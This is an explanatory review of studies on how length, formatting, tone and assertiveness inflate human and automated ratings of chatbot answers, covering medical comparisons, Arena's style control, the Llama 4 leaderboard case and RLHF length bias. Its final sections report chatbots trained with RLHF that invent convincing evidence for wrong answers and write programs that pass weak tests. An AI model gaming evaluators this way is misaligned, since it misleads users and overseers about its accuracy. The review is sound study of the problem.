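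All 12 programmers tested at least part of an answer on their own computers. They missed errors mostly when checking would have taken more work, such as reading long documentation. This suggests that an answer's appearance matters less when readers can easily test it, although the study had no group that couldn't test answers.

### Chatbots and doctors answering patients

Patients usually can't test medical advice before following it, but the best-known comparison of chatbots with doctors used health professionals as raters. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from the public that verified doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without being told which came from the doctor.

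The professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated the information in 78.5% of the chatbot's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' replies. But the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52.

Ayers and colleagues checked whether length mattered by looking only at the longer replies from doctors:

| Doctors' replies included | Chatbot preferred |
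|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

The chatbot's lead over an even split fell by more than half, from 28.6 points to 12.0. Even in this comparison, the chatbot's replies were much longer. The longest quarter of doctors' replies had about 62 words or more, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. If length itself caused the preference, comparing replies of equal length might have reduced the lead further. But doctors who wrote more may also have taken more care or had more to say, so the whole drop can't be attributed to length.

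Some of the extra length was useful. When someone asked about bleach splashed in an eye, the doctor said to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot explained how to flush it and for how long, and which symptoms needed urgent attention. In another case, where someone had hit their head on a metal bar, all three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored much higher for empathy, but on average they rated the quality of the doctor's information higher (4.67 against 4.33). An overall preference therefore doesn't show which reply the raters thought had the better information.

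Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators might have mistaken length for empathy. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, and they did not score accuracy separately. *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter responding to the paper, argued that writing on Reddit may have affected how much empathy the doctors expressed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computing professor Martyn Thomas pointed out that neither the doctor nor the chatbot had the patient's medical history.

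### Lay readers of the same kind of replies

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 1,454 American adults and 65 of the original questions. Each participant read a single reply and imagined being the patient. Some were told that a doctor had written it and others that a chatbot had, whether or not this was true. The chatbot's replies scored almost a point higher for quality on a five-point scale, whoever people believed had written them. Because each participant read only one reply, this advantage did not depend on seeing a long reply next to a short one.

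Trained assistants who did not know the source of the replies found equal amounts of medical jargon in them, so jargon probably doesn't explain the preference. They rated the doctors' replies as much more rushed (2.42 on a three-point scale, against 1.11 for the chatbot's), though a reply can seem rushed just because it is short. The chatbot's replies also contained more medical information, more reassurance and more encouragement to follow up. Ruben and colleagues did not equalise length or assess accuracy, so they can't tell whether readers rewarded useful content or length.

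The pattern also appears in messages from real medical records, not just on the forum, which may have made the doctors' replies unusually brief. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, had 30 lay people rate replies to questions that patients had sent to Stanford clinicians. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the chatbot's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. The chatbot's replies were nearly six times as long (1,471 characters against 254).

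Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones satisfied readers more (correlation 0.23). Among the chatbot's, the correlation was weaker (0.10) and not statistically significant. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest that very brief replies may lower satisfaction. That is plausible, since going from one sentence to four probably matters more than going from fifteen to eighteen. But chance could easily produce the difference between the two correlations, so the study is only weak evidence that the benefit of length levels off.

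*Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025) found that longer answers to patients' questions got higher quality scores overall, though this correlation came mainly from the specialists' own answers. The specialists' answers had a median length of 47 words, compared with 98 to 240 for the four chatbots.

Patients can find an answer slightly too long and still rate it as more complete than a shorter one. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. Doctors' answers averaged 2.4 and the chatbot's 3.4. Patients rated the chatbot's answers as more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and somewhat clearer. Completeness is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, but patients can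 only judge whether an answer seems complete, because they may not know what a doctor would consider missing.

*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026) also reports that users in a survey consistently preferred a chatbot's reply to a human reply to the same question. The largest difference was in how appropriate they found the length. The chatbot's reply was much longer and more elaborately structured, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell whether it communicated better. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, estimates that chatbots' replies score about one standard deviation higher for empathy, but most of the studies share this difference in length, and pooling them can't remove it.

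### Medical answers of similar length

Researchers can avoid this problem by matching the lengths of the answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 lay readers compared fact-checks of similar length, about 351 words for the human ones and 334 for the chatbot's.

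In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied trust in medical advice using answers that happened to be about equally long. The questions came from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. The language model GPT-3 answered 150 of them, and four physicians assessed its answers. By their combined scores, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

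In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Participants who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
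| How well readers understood it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Length can't be the reason, because the low-accuracy answers were the shortest on average. Ease of reading is a more likely cue. Participants found GPT-3's answers clearly easier to understand, and some of the doctors' answers were sloppy. One, about taping fingers for American football, contained several typing errors, and another repeated most of the patient's question before recommending a specialist. Careless writing was a poor guide to accuracy here, though a reader might reasonably take it as a sign of careless advice.

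The study is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than its title suggests, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. Four physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each answer was accurate, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" still went into the low group. The physicians may also have been too harsh. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate all the answers without knowing the source, and these six found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Three of the original four, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower.

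Lay readers who trusted GPT-3's answers as much as the doctors' therefore agreed, on average, with the physicians who did not know the source. More worryingly, the accuracy of GPT-3's answers made little difference to participants. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only 8 percentage points fewer than the high-accuracy ones, and were nearly as willing to follow their advice. An answer can therefore seem trustworthy without being long.

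### Longer answers that raters did not prefer

Professionals sometimes prefer the shorter human answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence: Physicians outperform ChatGPT in real‐world pharmacotherapy counselling* (2025) found that physicians answered questions about medicines better than ChatGPT, as judged by evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level. The physicians' answers had a median of 77 words and the chatbot's 186. The evaluators recognised at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers as written by AI, so a dislike of AI could have influenced their ratings, but the extra length did not make up for whatever they disliked.

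Extra length may not raise the ratings of answers that are already long. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about recovery from back surgery, which ranged from 227 to 582 words. Experts gave longer answers slightly lower scores for quality (a correlation of −0.24) and completeness (−0.22). Length was almost unrelated to accuracy or patient safety. Longer answers scored lower on quality for Claude but, if anything, higher for Gemini. The weak overall correlation could also arise because ChatGPT, which gave the shortest answers, was better for other reasons.

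The same difficulty affects a report that ordinary users prefer shorter answers. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) found that the shorter of two chatbot answers won 57.9% of comparisons in a set of conversations from 2023. This is a raw count, so if the better models happened to write shorter answers, users who cared only about quality would produce the same figure.

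These results are consistent with the experiments in which length raised ratings. A 50-word answer to a medical question often leaves out something useful, while a 500-word answer rarely does. Extra length should therefore help a very short answer and do little for a long one, even among readers who never use length as a cue. Measuring how much of the benefit is inflation would require lengthening the same medical answer without adding information, which the medical comparisons described here did not do.

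### Preferred clinical answers and safety

In a much larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether clinicians prefer safe answers. They analysed 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries had chosen the better of two answers and scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The winning answers were longer than the losing ones, and the researchers conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety.

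For 5,168 of the comparisons, they had all the ratings needed to see whether the preferred answer also scored higher on safety:

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated safer about 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the one they had rated more accurate about 97% of the time. The researchers emphasise that the preferred answer was often no better on harmlessness or accuracy, but in most of those cases the two answers had the same score on that measure, so the clinician had to choose on some other basis.

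This doesn't prove that their preferences were sound, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores. Someone who liked a long, well-presented answer may also have scored it as more accurate. The experts in Wu and Aji's experiment apparently did something similar when they rated long correct answers as more accurate than short ones. Independent safety scores from other clinicians would be a better test.

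Elhassan and colleagues also estimated how well different features predicted the choices, using pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice perfectly. Harmlessness and accuracy together reached 0.551. Length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which the researchers call "surface" features, did slightly better, at 0.588.

However, completeness is more than a surface quality in a medical answer, since leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous. The figure for surface features includes completeness, so it doesn't measure how much length alone influenced clinicians. The two sets of features also overlap a great deal, since clear and complete answers were often safe and accurate too. Even combined with signs of caution, such as refusing to answer, the two sets reached only 0.731. Adding the surface features to harmlessness and accuracy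 improved the prediction by about 0.18, while adding harmlessness and accuracy to the surface features improved it by about 0.14.

The case against preferences is stronger for ranking whole models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, got a negative harmlessness score in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models listed in the paper, the correlation between how much clinicians preferred a model and how often it failed on harmlessness works out at about −0.06, or practically none, although a figure in the paper gives −0.61, which does not match the listed values. The models also did not all answer the same questions, so a model's failure rate depends partly on the cases it got. Some had to interpret heart tracings, a task on which 87% of accuracy ratings were negative.

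That also makes it hard to judge whether longer answers were more dangerous. Long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (49.6% against 24.1%), but models may write more when a case is difficult, and long case descriptions also led to more failures. The paper's harmlessness failure rates of 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones are also hard to reconcile with its rates for the 12 listed models, none of which is above 18.0%.

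As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote whenever the preferred answer had a lower score for harmlessness or accuracy. Several models changed places in the new ranking. In the comparisons with complete ratings, this rule would reverse at most about 6% of votes, so the models that changed places were probably close to begin with. The rule can't correct a preference for length when both answers have the same safety scores, or when length has inflated those scores too.

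## Public votes between chatbots and the correction for style

Elhassan and colleagues could correct clinicians' votes because they also had safety and accuracy ratings for the same answers. The best-known public ranking of chatbots has only votes, which anyone can cast on its website. Since 2024, its operators have also estimated how the chatbots would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

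### How the site turns votes into ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026 and reported more than 5 million monthly users at the time.

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two chatbots, identified only as "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation and then picks a winner, calls it a tie or marks both answers as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the site reveals the chatbots' names count towards the ranking, so voters can't favour a chatbot for its famous name. They can still favour an answer because it is long or well formatted, and they don't have to check any facts.

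Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 240,000 early votes in *Chatbot Arena* and found that they agreed well with those of expert raters. The company Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with free public votes. Agreement with experts doesn't rule out inflation, because experts can share the public's preference for longer answers, as those in Wu and Aji's study did.

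To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each chatbot a strength, β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a chatbot whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. The formula is the same as the Elo formula in Wu and Aji's experiment, but in different units. Multiplying a difference in strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to rating points.

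Chess ratings change after every game, so the order of the games matters. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't improve with practice, so the Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once to find the strength scores that make those votes most probable. Each chatbot gets a single score, and anything that wins it votes raises that score, whether accuracy, a friendly tone or length.

### Adding length and formatting to the model

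LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced *style control*, a correction that estimates the ranking with answer length and formatting held equal. It adds a term for style to the model. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ measures how strongly length predicts the vote. The full version has similar terms for the number of headings, lists and bold passages.

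To calculate $z$, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths in tokens (words or parts of words) by their combined length. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then standardises these values, so that one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.33, for example, one unit would mean an answer twice as long as the other.

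The estimate of γ for length was 0.249. Suppose two chatbots are equally strong and A's answer is one unit longer. A's chance of winning is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249}} \approx 0.562$$

so A wins about 56% of the votes. The extra length is worth 0.249 × 174, or about 43 rating points.

The same arithmetic shows how the correction changes a rating. Suppose A's answers are always one unit longer than B's and A wins 60% of the votes. Without the correction, A rates 0.405 above B, or 70 points. The correction attributes 0.249 of that gap to length, which leaves A ahead by 0.156, or 27 points.

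The gap in length between A's and B's answers varies from question to question, which helps the model separate the effect of length from that of content. If A does better against B on questions where its answer is unusually long, and the same happens with other pairs of chatbots, the model attributes the difference to length. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from these votes alone whether A won because of its length or its content.

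### Which chatbots rose and fell

LMSYS presented style control as an answer to two common questions: why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why the Claude models ranked so low. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024:

| Chatbot | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
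| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The small models fell and the Claude models rose, as the critics had expected. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but with the full correction it stayed sixth overall. It did move from fourth to third in a separate ranking for hard questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

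LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor because the coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were much smaller than the one for length. The table doesn't fit that conclusion very well, since correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone.

Part of the explanation is that long answers tend to contain more formatting, so either feature can act as a proxy for the other. When LMSYS left length out of the statistical model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. A chatbot's correction also depends on how unusual its style is, so one that rarely uses lists or bold text can gain several places in the ranking even if each list adds few votes.

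### Newer estimates

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, on answers in French from 116 models. It adds measures of language, such as variety of vocabulary. Its main model, which used 127,092 votes, estimates how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raises the odds of winning. The last column converts this into the share of votes an answer with that advantage would win if the chatbots were otherwise equal.

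| Feature | Increase in odds | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | 6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | 3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | 1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Length matters much less here than in the 2024 estimate, where one unit corresponded to 56% of the votes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in length rather than the proportional one. They also included other features that overlap with length, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of each.

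Bold text was much less strongly associated with winning when people had exchanged several messages with the chatbots before voting, while the association between varied vocabulary and winning barely changed. People can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so they may rely less on formatting when they are more engaged. However, people chose whether to continue a conversation, so the longer conversations may have involved different people or questions.

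*RSI Arena* (2026) also found that length mattered less than some other features. In 795 votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained, the coefficients were 0.29 for lists, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length, and headings had no effect. The sample is small, and the result for lists disagrees with the French study. The newer results suggest that length is one of several features that matter, and that their relative importance varies from site to site.

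None of these features predicts individual votes well. The simplest French model, which used the chatbots' identities and formatting, correctly classified 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and adding length and all the language features raised this to only 64.2%. Small advantages can still change a ranking when many chatbots have similar scores. With the full correction, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved at least ten places, and the open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

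### Longer answers in ten Indian languages

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, recruited a very different group of raters through Karya, a company that pays people across India for digital work and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia. The questions covered health, finance and local culture. Examples include how to improve one's posture and how a debit card differs from a credit card. The answers came from 30 models, and three people judged each of the 21,690 pairs of answers on a smartphone. They chose one answer or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason.

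These raters slightly preferred the longer answer. The preference grew with the difference in length, but shrank when the difference exceeded 100 words. When the difference was between 40 and 100 words, GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and the human raters did so slightly more often. Many of the models were poor at these languages, so Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, in which case the raters noticed when the extra words were worthless.

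Watts and colleagues call this tendency to favor longer answers a bias, but the figure is a raw percentage, and the stronger models may have written longer answers. A *length bias* is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its quality justifies, so measuring it requires accounting for quality. Style control at least accounts for each chatbot's average strength.

The difference in length between two answers may also matter less to experts. In the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues, lawyers were not significantly more likely to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was wider (p = 0.206), though the longer answer was almost always the one written to a higher standard.

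In some settings the preference for longer answers almost disappears. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social skills through role-play, the longer answer won in only 51.05% of comparisons. The answers were short, and raters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The researchers credit these features, which is plausible, but they did not vary them, so it's unclear which one helped. Requiring a reason was probably not enough by itself, since Karya's raters also had to give one and still favoured longer answers.

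### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the second-place score that one of them, Maverick, had achieved on LMArena. But Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that the submitted version was an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality".

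LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters had liked. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, the model was asked what time it was and produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but avoided answering.

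| Version of Maverick | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental version | 2nd |
| Experimental version, with style control | 5th |
| Released version (12 April 2025) | 32nd |

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also promised to update its policies, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A spokesperson for Meta replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, in Meta's defence, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on the questions in standard tests.

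The fall from 2nd to 32nd may reflect a difference in the quality of the two versions' answers as well as in their style. The Decoder also notes that the gaps between scores were often marginal, so a modest difference in votes could move a model many places. Still, style control moved the experimental version down by only three places. If style accounted for much of the remaining gap, the correction failed to remove most of style's effect.

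One reason could be that style control did not yet include emojis or tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added both, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer from "very negative" to "very positive". Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick then fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

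A statistical correction covers only the features someone has thought to measure. But a model trained on people's votes can pick up features that win votes even if its developer doesn't know what they are.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test it again. Companies may still test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, a practice that Singh, Nan and colleagues criticise in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A company can therefore choose the variant that voters like best, as long as it releases that one.

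### Does the correction remove too much?

Style control is now the default for ordinary chat. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the site, labels the text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view", with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for length and formatting, and for loading time.

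The main objection to correcting for length is that people can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate, but A usually adds a useful warning that B leaves out, which makes its answers one unit longer. Voters who care only about usefulness might then choose A 56% of the time. If useful additions make answers longer across the site, the statistical model will attribute A's advantage to length and rate A and B as equal. It would give the same result if the extra text were padding and voters simply liked long answers. The votes and word counts are identical in the two cases, so analyzing them alone cannot distinguish inflation from a fair reward for completeness.

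Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in one new type of battle favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to remove that advantage. This correction is easier to defend than one for length, because length is often related to quality and screen position is not. How closely length is related to quality probably depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for chatbots that search the web, because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them first.

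When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that length might go together with quality. For example, a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step may give an answer that is both longer and better. LMSYS defended the correction as a first step that lets people see the effects of style and content separately. That is a good reason to publish both rankings but a weaker reason to make one of them the default, since many visitors will probably look only at that one.

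If the correction mostly removed inflation, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that have right and wrong answers. So far there is little sign that it does. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measured ability better. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between people's ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. These comparisons give no reason to treat the corrected ranking as a measure of substance alone. They don't show that the correction is useless either, because the *RSI Arena* result comes from only ten models and benchmarks miss much of what people want from a chatbot.

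The uncorrected ranking estimates which chatbot visitors prefer as it is, while the corrected one estimates which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. The corrected estimate assumes that changing those features would leave everything else the same. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may reasonably care more about the uncorrected ranking. Neither ranking measures whether the answers are true. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can see which chatbots' positions depend heavily on the correction.

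The site could measure how much of the preference for length is inflation by padding some of a chatbot's answers and comparing how often the padded and original versions win. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but its successor's 2025 analysis of emojis and tone was still observational.

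## Training chatbots on ratings that favour length and jargon

Developers use votes like Arena's to train chatbots as well as to rank them. If raters favour longer answers even slightly, training can give chatbots a strong tendency to write long ones.

### From preferences to habits

The standard method for training chatbots on ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters pick the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a question and an answer and scores the answer, until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses.

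The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People usually don't read these answers, so the chatbot learns to write whatever scores highly, even when the reward model's scores are wrong.

Without a limit, this process can produce nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, training would ideally end at the following point, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain:

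$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

Small differences in reward can have large effects because developers usually set β well below 1. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that raters in one dataset had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model that reproduced this preference and knew nothing else would score the longer answer 0.23 higher. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write a long answer or a short one:

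| Penalty strength β | Chance of a long answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.04 | 99.7% |

Singhal and colleagues used 0.04. Real training stops short of this ideal end point, and real answers differ in more than length, but raters with only a slight preference for longer answers can still end up with a chatbot that almost always writes long ones.

Training can make a chatbot's answers too long even if every rater judges correctly. Suppose long answers are better for 56% of questions and short ones for the other 44%. A reward model that learns only that long answers are better on average will push the chatbot towards long answers to every question. To avoid this, the reward model would have to learn which questions need long answers.

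### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots on three sets of preferences, starting from 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and now old. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical forum | Generated automatically |
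| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after normal training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

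To estimate how much of the gain in reward was due to length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. More remained on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

The length-only reward worked about as well as the real reward models. But language models imitating human raters judged the answers, and they may favour long answers themselves. That preference can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the chatbot trained with the length-only reward averaged only 118 tokens per answer, yet did better than picking the longest of eight answers from the chatbot before this training, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to reach the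 target length.

The preference for length grew before the chatbot's training began. On WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72, although raters had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. The reward models' predictions had low confidence for most pairs. Their high-confidence predictions mostly ranked the longer answer higher, and most of the mistakes among these were on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and these reward models seem to have learned it in place of harder ones.

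### Confident wording and wrong answers

Raters can also pass on other weaknesses to chatbots trained on their ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write more or less assertively, or in more or less complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers and another marked the errors in them. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors the crowd workers had missed.

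Crowd workers missed more factual errors when answers were assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Complex wording did not hide errors in this experiment. It slightly raised the perceived quality of answers but didn't significantly change how many factual errors the workers reported. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers than in ordinary ones.

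Factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer. A reward model trained on such scores would give accuracy little weight. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

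*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Chatbots either answered questions about a long story and argued for their answer, or wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

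| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

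The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained chatbots invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs they wrote were harder to read but more often passed the simple tests that judges wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in that study's code. The reward model never received the story, and the chatbot received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore had little chance to reward correct answers and mostly rewarded arguments that sounded right.

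When the critics supplied the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with the Arena-trained reward model and did not repeat the human study. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved but no longer fell as the reward rose, so both the missing text and the choice of model mattered.

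The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so the study is good evidence of what can happen when a reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers would try to provide the necessary information. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, because about a third of its task descriptions were cut short.

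### Do reward models exaggerate people's preferences?

A chatbot trained this way might write long or jargon-filled answers because people like them or because the reward model misjudges what people like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these explanations apart by giving people and models the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair were meant to differ only in length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness.

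To make a pair, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer with more of one feature. For length, they told it to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other, and not with the original, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways and both of these versions had been rewritten.

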